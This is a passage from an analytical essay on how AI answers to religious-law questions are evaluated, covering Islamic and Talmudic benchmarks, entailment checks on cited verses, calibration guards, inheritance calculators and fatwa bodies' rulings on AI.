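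That makes sense for pastoral advice, which seldom derives from a single verse, but it means that the scores don't measure whether the cited verses support the answer. One answer that the benchmark's designers present as high-scoring tells a hurt friend to forgive, citing Ephesians 4:32, and they credit it for adding that forgiveness doesn't require immediate reconciliation. The verse tells Christians to forgive each other as God forgave them but doesn't distinguish forgiveness from reconciliation, so an entailment check that compared the whole answer with the verse would probably fail the answer.

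### Right answers

Other tests compare a model's answer with a reference answer. Bhatia and colleagues built IslamicFaithQA, a set of 3,810 questions in Arabic and English, by having GPT-4.1 rewrite items from earlier datasets so that each has one short answer. A model's reply counts as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers acknowledge that many Islamic questions have several valid answers, depending on the school, and leave those to future work. Excluding them makes the grading much more reliable, but it also removes the questions on which two accepted sets of premises give different verdicts. The argument against certification depends on those questions.

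Most of the multilingual models in the study scored below 30%. A small model, Qwen3-4B, got 22% right by itself, 39% with retrieved verses from the Quran, and 49% when it could search repeatedly and inspect verses before answering. The best system reached 57%. The models were fairly small, so these scores are a poor guide to today's strongest systems, but the gains from retrieval are large. They show that access to verses helps a model find the right answer, but not that the verses it found support that answer, because accuracy depends only on the answer. A model that learned a ruling in training can retrieve an irrelevant verse and still be marked correct.

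*Sacred or Synthetic* includes disputed questions and scores each answer against the ruling of a named Sunni school. GPT-4o had the highest score of the models tested in English, with 46% of its answers fully correct, and tied for the highest in Arabic, with 28%. Its English scores ranged from 37% for the Maliki school to 56% for the Hanafi school. The researchers tentatively attribute this gap to the larger amount of Hanafi material online. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do much better.

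Naming the school fixes the set of premises, which a test of support would also have to do. But *Sacred or Synthetic* compares one ruling with another and doesn't examine how either was derived from scripture. A second experiment tested whether models admit ignorance. Its prompts warned the model that it would go to jail for answering when it had any doubt, and Gemini then declined 90% of the Arabic questions and got only about 1% wrong. The prompts also told models not to include proofs from the Quran or the Prophet's practice, so an entailment check would have no cited proof to compare with the ruling.

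Comparing a model's verdict with a reference answer can't detect a bad derivation, either. A model could defend compensation for a lost eye with an argument the Talmud rejects, and its verdict would still match the reference.

### Explaining the ruling

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) went further and tested whether models can explain a ruling. An expert in Islamic law extracted questions from 38 law books from seven schools (four Sunni-majority schools, the Zahiris and two Shi'i schools). The team turned these questions into 718 test items across 13 tasks and tested nine models on them. GPT-5 had the highest overall score, with 67.65% correct.

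More than half of the items behind that overall score are questions about who wrote a book, when, in which school, or whether the book discusses some concept. The score is the plain average of the 13 task scores, so each task counts equally, however few items it has. One answer in the task comparing schools, which has only five items, changes a model's overall score by about 1.5 percentage points, whereas one answer in the largest task, which has 267 items, changes it by 0.03.

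The most relevant task has 63 items about the effective cause of a ruling or the reasoning behind it. In one item, the model must explain why the sale of "one of two garments" is invalid according to *al-Mabsut*, a large Hanafi law book, and connect its answer to *munaza'ah* (dispute). The buyer and seller might quarrel about which garment they agreed on. GPT-5 answered 82.54% of the items correctly. This is encouraging, but the garment question already names the main idea, so it tests whether a model can explain a cause more than whether it can find one.

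Models did worse when they had to list the conditions of a ruling, with a best score of 56%. Elmahjub and colleagues suggest that a model can explain a rationale from its general understanding, but needs exact knowledge of the text to list conditions. This is worrying for a check on scripture, because a model could fluently explain why the Torah punishes a rebellious son but leave out the conditions that exempt nearly every boy.

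Models also tended to accept false premises in questions. One item contains the false claim that a marriage needs four male witnesses and asks what happens if only three are present. Six of the nine models accepted the false premise in items like this more than 40% of the time, and the worst did so 86% of the time.

An AI judge compared each final answer with the expert's but did not score the reasoning. The researchers excluded grounding in the text as a criterion because the prompts already named the source. The sources are law books, in which jurists have already interpreted scripture. Someone who knows why al-Mabsut forbids the sale of "one of two garments" may not know which verse or hadith supports the prohibition.

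*SAHM*, by Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), is a benchmark of 14,380 items on Arabic finance. One of its tasks draws on the standards of AAOIFI, an organisation that sets rules for Islamic banks. The researchers used a language model to draft questions from excerpts and told it to stick to the ruling stated in the excerpt, without hypothetical cases or outside knowledge. Experts then corrected the drafts. GPT-5 scored 8.8 out of 10 on this task.

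An entailment check should work well on excerpts like these. If a standard forbids a bank from selling goods before it owns them, that standard supports the sentence "The bank must own the goods before it sells them." The jurists who wrote the standard had to start from texts such as Quran 2:275, which permits trade and forbids *riba*, roughly usury or interest, but doesn't list the contracts that count as *riba*. A good result on the standards therefore shows little about how well a check would work on the verse.

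### Claims compared with their sources

Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, came closer to testing citations. They had GPT-4o, Ansari and Fanar (an Arabic-focused model from Qatar) each write essays on the same 50 titles from Islamic blogs. OpenAI's o3 model then looked up the references with a Quran search tool and a web search, and marked each as confirmed, partially confirmed, unverified or refuted. On use of sources, GPT-4o scored 3.38 out of 5, Ansari 3.32 and Fanar 1.82.

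In the printed logs, o3 makes quite different kinds of judgement. One essay cites "There is no compulsion in religion" as Quran 2:62. The words come from 2:256, so o3 refuted the citation. This judgement concerns only wording, so anyone with a copy of the Quran can confirm it, and jurists of every school would agree.

Another essay described the animal sacrifice at Eid al-Adha as recommended but not obligatory. o3 chose "partially confirmed" because most scholars agree, but the Hanafi school considers the sacrifice obligatory. That judgement depends on how scripture is interpreted. Hanafis cite Quran 108:2, which tells the Prophet to pray to his Lord and sacrifice, but other schools don't take the verse to create a duty for every Muslim who can afford an animal. "Partially confirmed" describes the disagreement fairly, but it isn't the correct answer for a Shafi'i reader, for whom the essay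 is right, or for a Hanafi reader, for whom it is wrong.

A third case mixes the two. Fanar wrote that men and women have equal capacity to testify, citing Quran 2:282 but linking to Quran 65:2. Verse 2:282 asks for two men, or one man and two women, to witness a debt, so o3 correctly judged that it does not support the claim. The verse's wording is enough to assess the citation, but not to settle the law of testimony. Ibn al-Qayyim, a fourteenth-century Hanbali jurist, argued that the verse is guidance for creditors on protecting themselves, not a rule about what evidence judges may accept.

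The next refutation in the log is that 65:2 is unrelated because it concerns divorce and not testimony. This is a mistake, since the verse includes an instruction for a couple who separate or reunite to call two just witnesses. Abdullah Yusuf Ali translates the witnesses as "two persons", which a defender of equal testimony could cite with some reason, although many jurists take the masculine Arabic to mean men. Mushtaq and colleagues report that they double-checked these refutations and found no need for corrections. They may still be right that the verse doesn't support Fanar's claim.

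The reference source also affected the results. One essay stated that Islam doesn't explicitly forbid birthday celebrations, and o3 only partially confirmed it because the website IslamQA forbids them. Egypt's official fatwa body, Dar al-Ifta, allows them. If the web search had returned the Egyptian ruling instead, the essay might have received a better mark.

The scoring deducts points for wrong verse numbers, missing sources and disputed rulings alike, so a developer can't tell from a score of 3.38 how many of GPT-4o's citations have incorrect wording and how many depend on a school's premises.

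### Real cases cited for the wrong point

Secular lawyers recognise the error of citing a real source for something it doesn't establish. *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of commercial AI legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues, calls such answers "misgrounded" and counts both misgrounded and false answers as hallucinations. Elmahjub and colleagues report that, in this study, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of queries and Westlaw's tool on 33%, compared with 43% for the GPT-4 baseline. Both legal tools retrieve real documents, so access to genuine sources didn't prevent hallucination. These rates don't separate misgrounded answers from false ones.

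In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) measured how well language models detect unsupported citations. Lawyers often follow a citation with a short note in brackets, such as "(holding that the threat was a crime)". The researchers generated 3,396 such notes from 85 decisions of New York's highest court. A quarter of the notes are accurate, half contradict the decision and a quarter describe something that isn't in it. Seven models, each given the full decision, then labelled every note.

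The best of the seven, Gemini 3 Flash, was right about 97% of the notes and passed 3.47% of the unsupported ones. The weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, passed 19.21% of them. The models caught contradictions more often than missing support. Overall, they passed 4.3% of the notes that contradicted the decision and 15.4% of those that described something absent from it. Gemini's result may slightly overstate its accuracy, because the same model had selected the real notes that the researchers used as patterns for the artificial ones.

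Even if a checker rarely accepts bad citations, many of the citations it accepts can be bad. About 9% of the notes that Gemini accepted were unsupported, because three-quarters of the notes in the test were bad. The share would be lower in an ordinary legal brief, where most citations are good.

Demir and Canbaz also describe an error that looks like a false fail. One note said that an appeal involved "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision mentions only a violation of Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600(2)(a), the New York law against doing that. Since the decision doesn't contain the description, the researchers label the note "not found" and count models as wrong if they accepted it, which is consistent with their definition. But a New York lawyer would accept the citation, because the lawyer knows or can look up what the statute forbids. The missing premise is a single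 public text, which is much easier to supply than a school's theory of analogy.

The comparison with scripture has limits. A note beginning "holding that" reports what a court decided, so it should be compared with the decision itself. American lawyers don't rely on that comparison to learn whether the decision is still good law. They check a citator, a database of later decisions that overrule or limit earlier ones. Someone who checks a verdict against Quran 2:240 also needs to know whether a later verse overrides it, but scholars disagree about which verse came later.

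### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures how often an entailment check gives a false pass or a false fail on a scriptural ruling. Demir and Canbaz report error rates of this kind, but for court decisions. *Sacred or Synthetic* includes rulings for each school, but doesn't test whether a cited passage supports them. The predictions about "eye for eye", beer and the three *quru'* may therefore be wrong for particular checks, and they don't show how common such errors are.

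A study that measured these errors would need items that each combine a passage, a verdict and a school. Most should come from answers that language models give to real users, since the error rates depend on which passages models cite. The researchers could add constructed items for rarer cases, such as abrogated verses. They could also start from *Sacred or Synthetic*. The Prophet's funeral prayer for the Negus, combined with the verdict "Muslims should pray for a dead person whose body is elsewhere", gives four items, one for each Sunni school. The passage supports the verdict in two of the four.

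Jurists trained in the relevant school would decide whether the passage supports the verdict and write down the premises they used. Ordinary readers would separately label the same passage-verdict pairs for entailment. Their labels matter because a check can disagree with the jurists for two reasons.

| Check | Ordinary readers | Jurists of the school | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Entailed | No support | False pass that a more accurate entailment check would repeat |
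| Pass | Not entailed | No support | False pass because the check misjudged the text |
| Fail | Not entailed | Support | False fail that a more accurate entailment check would repeat |
| Fail | Entailed | Support | False fail because the check misjudged the text |

If most errors fall in the first and third rows, better entailment checks won't help much.

Using $c$ for the result of the check and $S$ for the jurists' label, the two main error rates are:

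$$\text{false pass rate} = P(c=1 \mid S=0), \qquad \text{false fail rate} = P(c=0 \mid S=1).$$

The researchers should report false pass and false fail rates for each school, along with the share of passes and the share of fails that are wrong, because a developer sees only the check's result, not the jurists' label. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 900 of 1,000 citations support their verdicts, and that a check has a false pass rate of 30% and a false fail rate of 20%. It passes 720 good citations and 30 bad ones, so only 4% of its passes are wrong. But it fails 180 good citations and 70 bad ones, so 72% of its fails are wrong. A developer who deleted every sentence that failed would mostly delete rulings that their citations support.

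The study would need roughly 385 unsupported pairs to estimate a false pass rate of about 10% to within three percentage points with 95% confidence, or about 1,540 to reach that precision for each of the four Sunni schools. The pairs should also come from many passages, because ten verdicts citing the same verse may all go wrong for the same reason. Even if a check made no false passes on 300 independent unsupported pairs, its true false pass rate could still be as high as 1%.

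Translations can change the result, as with "wine" and "intoxicants" in Quran 5:90, so researchers should check each item in the original language and in several translations. They would also have to find out whether an AI judge was using the passage or relying on memory of the ruling. Demir and Canbaz found that models sometimes passed a claim because it was legally accurate, even though the decision didn't contain it, and a judge may do the same with a famous verse. Elmahjub and colleagues favoured less widely circulated law books to reduce the effect of memory. A study of scripture can't avoid famous verses, but it can include little-known rulings based on them and compare the results.

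The hardest part may be getting reliable labels from the jurists. When two experts independently graded 140 answers for IslamicLegalBench, their scores had a kappa of 0.73, which is good but well short of perfect agreement, even though they had reference answers. Jurists deciding whether a verse supports a ruling would have no reference answers. Jurists within the same school also disagree, as Abu Hanifa and his student al-Shaybani did about small amounts of beer. A single label of "supported" or "unsupported" for the whole Hanafi school would hide that dispute, so the jurists would need a third option for rulings disputed within their own school.

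## Adding the missing premises to the check

If jurists write down the premises behind their rulings, a developer can add those premises to the passage before running the check. For the lost eye, the developer might add this sentence to Exodus 21:24: "Where the Torah's injury laws say 'X for X', the attacker must pay the value of X." With both texts, the check should pass the verdict that the attacker owes compensation and fail the verdict that he must lose an eye, the reverse of its likely results for the verse alone.

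For the three *quru'*, the developer can store a set of premises for each school and use the one that matches the user. The Shafi'i set needs at least two premises: that the *quru'* are the intervals between periods, and that the interval in which the husband divorces his wife counts as the first. Without the second premise, a check could count three full intervals and make the woman divorced on 1 March wait four weeks too long. With both premises, Hanafi and Shafi'i users can get different results for the same verse, so the argument against certification no longer applies. Users can also see the premises behind an answer. A Shafi'i woman who reads "This answer takes *quru'* to mean menstrual periods" knows that it doesn't follow her school.

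All this depends on someone adding the right premises, and an entailment check doesn't test whether they are right.

### A premise that makes anything pass

Suppose the developer adds "If Exodus 21:24 contains the words 'eye for eye', the attacker must pay compensation." The verse does contain those words, so the verdict follows. But the developer could also add "If Exodus 21:24 contains the words 'eye for eye', men must not wear hats", and the ban on hats would follow just as validly. A premise of this form can connect any passage to any verdict, so passing the check doesn't show that the passage supports the verdict. A language model that has to supply the missing premise could easily write one like this, because it is the shortest way to close the gap.

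The developer can insist on general premises, which have consequences for other cases and can therefore turn out to be wrong. The sages rejected Rabbi Shimon ben Yohai's argument about the blind attacker by applying its premise to a killer who was already dying. The sentence about hats has no consequences for any other verse, so nobody could refute it that way.

It isn't enough for the added premise to be general, though. "Every verse that mentions an eye forbids hats" is general but absurd, and adding it would still let a ban on hats pass an entailment check.

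### Premises that leave the passage idle

A developer might instead add the premise "Halakha requires anyone who puts out an eye to pay compensation." The check will then pass the verdict even if the answer cites an unrelated verse, such as Genesis 1:1, because the added premise already states the verdict.

A simple test detects this. Run the check twice, once with the passage and once without it. With $M$ for the added premises, the passage $p$ contributes to the verdict $v$ only if

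$$c(p, M, v) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad c(\varnothing, M, v) = 0.$$

The ALCE benchmark uses the same idea to find irrelevant citations. Here are some predicted results for Exodus 21:24:

| Added premise | Verdict | With the verse | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If Exodus 21:24 says 'eye for eye', the attacker must pay." | He must pay. | Pass | Fail |
| "Halakha makes the attacker pay." | He must pay. | Pass | Pass |
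| "Where the injury laws say 'X for X', the attacker pays the value of X." | He must pay. | Pass | Fail |
| "Where the injury laws say 'X for X', the attacker loses X." | He must lose an eye. | Pass | Fail |

The test catches only a premise that states the ruling outright. It misses the "if" premise, which does need the verse, so a developer needs both the test and the requirement that premises be general.

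The test can also misclassify a supporting passage as idle. If the premises include the hadith "every intoxicant is khamr, and every intoxicant is forbidden", the ban on beer still follows after the developer removes Quran 5:90, although many jurists would consider the verse sufficient too. It is therefore better to test each line of argument separately.

Another problem is that a language model that has memorized the verse can still use it after the passage is removed from the prompt. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied when a small language model adds a citation to an answer. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same structure. A developer could adapt this method by replacing "wine" in Quran 5:90 with "honey". If the judge still passes the ban on beer, it isn't relying on the text in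 the prompt.

A passage can be idle without anything having gone wrong. The rabbis sometimes attach a verse to a rule they made themselves and call the verse an *asmachta*, something to lean on, without claiming that the rule comes from it. The removal test would correctly find such a verse idle, but that wouldn't make the rule invalid.

### Premises that nobody accepts

The argument in the last row of the table passes both tests, because its premise is general and it needs the verse. But it leads to the penalty that halakha rejects, so a Karaite would accept it and a rabbi would not. An entailment check takes its premises as given, so it will pass both the literalist's argument and the rabbi's.

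A database could list the premises each school accepts, but the developer would have to keep the lists separate. If the check receives both readings of *quru'*, its premises contradict each other, and in classical logic contradictory premises entail every sentence.

Premises from different schools can also be consistent with each other and still lead to a verdict that neither school accepts. Hanafi law lets an adult woman marry without a guardian, and Maliki law doesn't require witnesses at the moment of the contract. Someone who combines the two could conclude that a couple may contract a marriage with neither a guardian nor witnesses. A Hanafi jurist would reject this marriage because it has no witnesses, and a Maliki jurist because it has no guardian. In *Resolving Family Issues*, Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir ‘Ayyad, warns that an AI system may combine opinions from different contexts and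 reach a conclusion that no qualified scholar would endorse.

### Achilles' notebook

It might seem that a patient developer could write down everything, including the rules for using the premises. Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) shows why this can't work for every rule. Achilles presents an argument from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
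- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't yet accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant one more premise, (C) "If A and B are true, Z must be true." The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes it in his notebook. But the Tortoise still doesn't accept Z, because he would first have to grant that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes that down as well, and months later they are still adding premises.

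At some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion instead of adding another premise. This causes no problem in ordinary logic, because a language model that reads "if A, then B" and "A" will usually conclude B without being told that it may. Most interpretive premises cause no problem either, because anyone can write them down, as with the meaning of *quru'*.

The difficulty comes with methods of reasoning that ordinary readers don't use. One example is *dayyo*, the rabbis' limit on arguments from the lesser to the greater. Rabbi Tarfon set it aside for the goring ox because it would have left his argument with nothing to prove. To get the Sages' result, a developer has to add a premise that the rule applies even then. If the check still gets the wrong answer, the developer can add that Rabbi Tarfon's second argument depends on the half payment for goring in the street, and finally that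 the owner pays half. That last premise is the ruling itself, so the check no longer has to work out how the rule applies, as it would with a more general premise.

### Where the argument over a premise takes place

Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958) distinguishes the parts of an everyday argument. In Toulmin's example, someone claims that Harry is a British subject, on the ground that he was born in Bermuda. If a listener asks what his birthplace has to do with it, the speaker can give the *warrant* that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. If the listener doubts the warrant, the speaker needs separate *backing* for it, which here means the British nationality laws. The claim can also have exceptions, for example if both of Harry's parents were foreigners.

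An interpretive premise is usually a warrant, a rule for getting from the passage to the verdict. With that premise added, the check tests whether the passage and the warrant together entail the verdict. But a Karaite and a rabbi dispute the warrant's backing, the reasons for accepting it, which the check doesn't test.

A developer could run a second check, with the backing as the source and the warrant as the sentence to test. That would work well for Harry, because nationality laws state who is a subject. It would work less well for the premise that God forbade wine because it intoxicates. Its backing is a hint in the next verse, a comparison with lawful drinks and a view about what a lawgiver would care about. Most jurists find this convincing, but it doesn't contain the warrant the way a statute does.

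Toulmin also observed that backing differs from field to field. Maimonides backs the monetary reading of "eye for eye" with a tradition he traces to Moses. Rabbinic Jews consider this about the strongest backing there is, while Karaites don't count it as backing at all.

### One bottle of beer

Suppose a Muslim asks about a half-litre bottle of beer with 5% alcohol. A model answers that he may not drink it and cites Quran 5:90. Written out as a chain, the ruling looks roughly like this:

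| Step | What can test it |
|---|---|
| 1. Quran 5:90 contains the quoted words. | Database lookup |
| 2. The verse forbids khamr. | Entailment check |
| 3. No later rule has lifted the ban. | Qualified scholar, though a lookup can report what scholars agree on |
| 4. Khamr includes grape wine. | Lookup in dictionaries and commentaries |
| 5. God forbade wine because it intoxicates. | Qualified scholar |
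| 6. The user's school extends a ruling to new cases with the same cause. | Database lookup |
| 7. This beer can intoxicate. | Calculation from its alcohol content |
| 8. The ban covers even a small glass. | Qualified scholar |
| 9. So the user may not drink the beer. | Entailment check on steps 2 and 4–8 |
| 10. Nothing in the user's situation makes an exception. | Qualified scholar, after asking questions |

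Some of the steps are easy. Scholars regard 5:90 as the last of several verses that restricted wine by stages, so step 3 is much safer here than for the verse about a widow's maintenance. The Sunni schools that use analogy accept step 6 and the Zahiris don't, which can be looked up without deciding who is right.

Step 7 needs arithmetic. The bottle contains 25 millilitres of pure alcohol. To get the same amount from an "alcohol-free" beer at 0.05%, a person would have to drink 50 litres, which nobody could do. A jurist also has to decide whether a drink counts as an intoxicant only if a person could get drunk on it.

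The entailment check is most useful at step 9. If the chain leaves out step 5, a good check should show that the conclusion no longer follows, so the developer knows a premise is missing. The check can't determine whether step 5 is true. On step 10, most jurists allow a choking person with nothing else to drink to swallow wine, and presumably beer too.

Citing the hadith "every intoxicant is khamr" instead shortens the chain of reasoning, because nobody has to find the cause of the ban. But it adds the question of whether the Prophet said those words. Databases can supply a grade of authenticity for many hadiths, but the grade is a scholar's judgment. A scholar must also decide whether to follow the older Hanafi reading of "intoxicant".

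Small errors accumulate in a chain like this. If each of the ten steps had a 95% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, the whole chain would be right only about 60% of the time.

### "According to Maimonides"

A model can avoid most of the chain by citing a law code instead of scripture and making a narrower claim. If it writes "According to Maimonides, the attacker must pay for the damage" and cites *The Laws of Injury and Damages*, an entailment check can test the claim well because the code states the rule. This fully solves the problem for a reader who wants to know what Maimonides wrote.

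Most people who ask a religious question want to know what they should do. Maimonides writes that rice and beans are not leaven, even if rice flour swells like dough, so the sentence "According to Maimonides, Jews may eat rice on Passover" would rightly pass the check. But Ashkenazi Jews have a long-standing custom of not eating rice on Passover, and an Ashkenazi user who relied on that sentence would break the custom. The missing premise is now about which authorities and customs bind the user, and Maimonides's code doesn't supply it.

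This repair also hides the backing. Maimonides left most of his sources and proofs out of the code to make it easier to use. His contemporary Abraham ben David of Posquières complained that without them, a judge with a tradition or proof of his own couldn't tell why he should give it up for Maimonides' opinion.

Ansari, the assistant for Muslims, follows a version of this policy. In *Ansari* (2026), Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues explain that it searches the Quran, hadith collections, Quran commentary and an encyclopedia of Islamic law of about 18,000 pages. Its instructions forbid it to attribute a ruling to a scholar without a reference that it can retrieve. This should prevent many invented rulings, but its developers conclude that grounding answers in sources is necessary and not sufficient. On IslamicLegalBench, it answered 78% of the simplest questions correctly but only 44% of those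 of moderate complexity, which need legal reasoning more than retrieval. (It did better on the most complex ones, at 59%.)

### A judge that fills the gaps silently

A strong language model may not need written premises. If it has learned the Talmud's interpretation of Exodus 21:24, it can classify the verse as supporting compensation, and it will often be right where a small NLI model is wrong. This may be the most practical fix, and it should work better as models improve.

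But the result doesn't show which premises the judge used. If it approves "A divorced woman may not remarry until her third menstrual period has ended", it has followed the Hanafi reading, perhaps without the developer's or the user's knowledge. Such preferences can persist even when the instructions discourage them. Ansari's prompt tells it to present the main positions fairly and not to declare one legitimate position correct. In May 2026 Ansari led the public leaderboard of IslamicMMLU, a test of 10,013 multiple-choice questions, yet Kadous and colleagues report that its answers on Islamic law leaned towards the Shafi'i school.

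The developer can ask the judge to list its premises before it decides, and then test them one at a time, which makes errors much easier to find. The list may still differ from what actually produced the result. Van Dort and Heuss examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that its decision to add a citation depended heavily on simple cues, such as the same name appearing in both the question and the document. When they strengthened the parts of the model that encourage citation, it added more than 90% of the citations it had previously left out, and its answers hardly changed. Evidently the model could produce an answer and a citation by partly separate routes. The finding may not carry over to a strong judge, because they studied one small model that was writing answers to simple factual questions rather than judging answers.

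A simple test is to change the user's school in the prompt. The judge's result for the *quru'* verdict should change with it. If it doesn't, the judge is using one school's premises for everyone.

### Calibrating a check on expert labels

A developer can also accept that the check makes mistakes and try to limit how many get through. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI-written summaries of scientific papers.

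The researchers first ran five checks on the same summaries. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending only on the check. Much of the difference came from strict checks that rejected good citations. On claims that people had labelled, the strictest check accepted only 25% of the supported ones. The most lenient accepted 90% of them, but also almost half of the unsupported ones. When the researchers compared three of the checks on 300 citations, they found that one check accepted 60 to 80% of the citations that another had flagged.

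So a report that "3% of our citations are unsupported" means little without the name of the check. The researchers' remedy is a *conformal guard*, which uses human labels to choose a threshold. It needs a check that gives each citation a score between 0 and 1, and a sample of $n$ citations that people have labelled as unsupported. The developer chooses a tolerance $\alpha$, sorts the $n$ scores from lowest to highest, and takes the score in position

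$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold. The guard flags every new citation that scores at or below it.

With 99 bad citations and a tolerance of 10%, $k$ is 90. If a new bad citation resembles the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls at or below the 90th score at least 90% of the time. The argument works however bad the check is, because a worse check just produces a threshold that flags more good citations.

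The condition that new bad citations resemble the old ones is easy to violate. Goo and colleagues calibrated their guard on easy cases, in which the cited passage came from the right paper but didn't answer the question. They then tested it on harder cases from a different dataset, which people had labelled as unsupported. The threshold that should have caught 90% of these caught only 37%. Recalibrating on harder cases restores the guarantee, but people then have to review more citations.

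For scripture, the developer would need bad citations labelled by jurists of the user's school, including plausible ones like the lost eye. Suppose the wrong verdict, about the lost eye, scores 0.95 and the right one, about compensation, scores 0.10. A threshold that flags the wrong verdict must be at least 0.95, so it also flags the right one and nearly everything else. The guarantee would still hold, but only because a scholar would be reviewing almost every citation. Scoring the right verdict above the wrong one would take a different scorer, such as one trained on that school's labels.

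The guarantee also applies to the catch rate, not to any particular conclusion. If 100 of 1,000 citations are bad, a guard with a tolerance of 10% lets through about ten of them on average, and a user who reads a single passed verdict can't tell whether it is one of the ten. The guard doesn't test whether a conclusion is true, either. The researchers found close to zero agreement between their check's results and whether medical studies had reached a "yes" or a "no", as they expected from a tool that only compares a claim with a passage.

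One feature of the guard would suit religious answers well. When it flags a citation, it first looks among the other retrieved passages for one that supports the sentence. If none does, it marks the citation as unverified instead of deleting it and leaves the sentence for a person to review. In a test on research papers, simple word matching put the right passage first 69% of the time. A sentence about compensation that failed the check with Exodus 21:24 might end up with a citation to the Mishnah instead.

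### Inheritance by calculator

Some areas of religious law are regular enough to turn into a program, and Islamic inheritance is the best example. Suppose a woman dies and leaves 70,000 dinars, a husband and two full sisters, but no children or parents. Quran 4:12 gives a husband half if his wife left no child, and 4:176 gives two sisters two-thirds. Together that makes 7/6 of the estate. Sunni jurists reduce every share in proportion, a procedure called *'awl*, so the husband gets 3/7 and the sisters share 4/7:

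| | Share in the verse | Sunni law | Twelver Shi'i law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1/2 | 30,000 | 35,000 |
| Each sister | 1/3 | 20,000 | 17,500 |

Twelver Shi'i jurists reject *'awl*. They pay the husband his full half and let the sisters bear the shortfall.

An entailment check given Quran 4:12 would wrongly pass "The husband inherits half" for a Sunni family and wrongly fail "The husband inherits three-sevenths", which is his share under Sunni law. An inheritance calculator avoids both mistakes because its programmers have already chosen the premises.

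*Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system from Qatar with calculators for Sunni inheritance and for zakat, the obligatory alms. It first sorts each question into one of nine types, which it did correctly for 90% of 700 test questions. The inheritance calculator then assigns the fixed shares, gives any remainder to relatives on the father's side in order of priority, and makes adjustments such as *'awl*. If the Sunni schools disagree, it prints their results side by side. For example, if a man leaves only a grandfather and a full brother, Hanafi law gives everything to the grandfather, while most other jurists divide the estate equally between them. Printing both results is better than choosing one silently, although a family still has to know which school it follows.

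Even with its calculators, Fanar-Sadiq scored 72% on QIAS 2025, a multiple-choice test of inheritance cases, compared with 94.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. Abbas and colleagues suggest that it may compute the right shares and then pick the wrong answer option. That is plausible, but the scores don't separate this error from others, such as a wrong list of heirs.

Newer tests can check the separate steps of the reasoning. According to Mouhoub, MAWARITH contains 12,500 Arabic inheritance cases with the full reasoning and exact shares. The 2026 edition of QIAS scores a system at each stage: finding the heirs, excluding relatives whom closer ones block, assigning shares, adjusting them and computing the final amounts. In the case of the husband and two sisters, a system that assigned the right shares but did not apply *'awl* would lose marks at the adjustment stage. This is the same approach as the chain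 for the bottle of beer, applied to an area where a computer can test nearly every step.

Even in inheritance law, someone has to interpret the verses before a computer can apply them. Abdelwahab proves that a computer can exactly solve any inheritance case in a defined class, since each one is a finite set of linear equations and inequalities. But the Arabic word for siblings in 4:12 and 4:176 can refer to full siblings, siblings through the father or siblings through the mother, which allows nine combinations across the two verses. If the word refers to the same siblings in both, the verses appear to conflict, because 4:12 gives a lone sister a sixth and 4:176 gives her half. The historian David Powers concluded that the text was incoherent. Muslim jurists apply 4:12 to siblings through the mother and 4:176 to the others, which removes the conflict. Abdelwahab is right that a contradiction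 under one reading doesn't make the law inconsistent, but solving the equations can't show which reading is correct.

### Who may give a ruling

Many religious authorities would object to these repairs even if they worked perfectly. Aaj News' *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (January 2026) reported a ruling by Dar al-Ifta that Muslims may not rely independently or entirely on applications such as ChatGPT to interpret the Quran. According to iAfrica's summary, Dar al-Ifta objects that these systems mix sources of very different quality, have no scholar supervising them, and lack a recognised method of interpretation.

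A separate ruling, Dar al-Ifta's *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, says that relying on AI applications for a fatwa is also impermissible. One reason it gives is that their answers are sometimes wrong or contradict established law, and that no current application has a scholar's flexibility. Better systems could at least weaken this objection. The other reason is that a mufti must be an honest and upright Muslim who is answerable for what he says. ‘Ayyad likewise argues that AI doesn't bear a mufti's responsibility. Greater accuracy would not answer this objection, which concerns who gives the ruling rather than whether it is correct.

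But checking a quotation or computing a share isn't giving a ruling, and Dar al-Ifta seems to allow AI to help with such tasks. The ruling on the Quran prohibits *complete* reliance, and according to Sada El-Balad it accepts that AI may help people find general information. Ahmed Abdel-Azim, a mufti at the institution, told the same outlet that people may use AI as a preliminary aid if a trustworthy scholar reviews the result. ‘Ayyad lists calculating, comparing and retrieving among the things AI can do. If the quotation, the arithmetic and the final inference in the ten steps about beer have already been checked, a scholar can spend the time on the cause of the ban and the user's circumstances.

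Institutions already divide the work in roughly this way, though they don't always divide it where a programmer would. ‘Ayyad told Sada El-Balad that Haseen, an Egyptian fatwa platform, explains general rules but refers complicated personal cases, including inheritance cases, to a mufti. The arithmetic of an inheritance may be easy, but a mufti might first have to find out whether a divorce was valid or whether the dead man had already given his house to a son.

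IslamOnline's *Katara Tech Forum 2026* describes Fatwa Chat, a service of Qatar's religious affairs ministry that searches more than 400,000 verified fatwas and refers new and complex questions to human muftis. Every answer it retrieves comes from an accountable scholar, which meets the objection about responsibility better than a newly generated ruling would. But the software still has to determine whether the user's question is the same as one that a mufti has already answered. If it gives a young man a fatwa on kissing while fasting that a mufti wrote for an old man, it has made a legal judgment that no scholar has reviewed.
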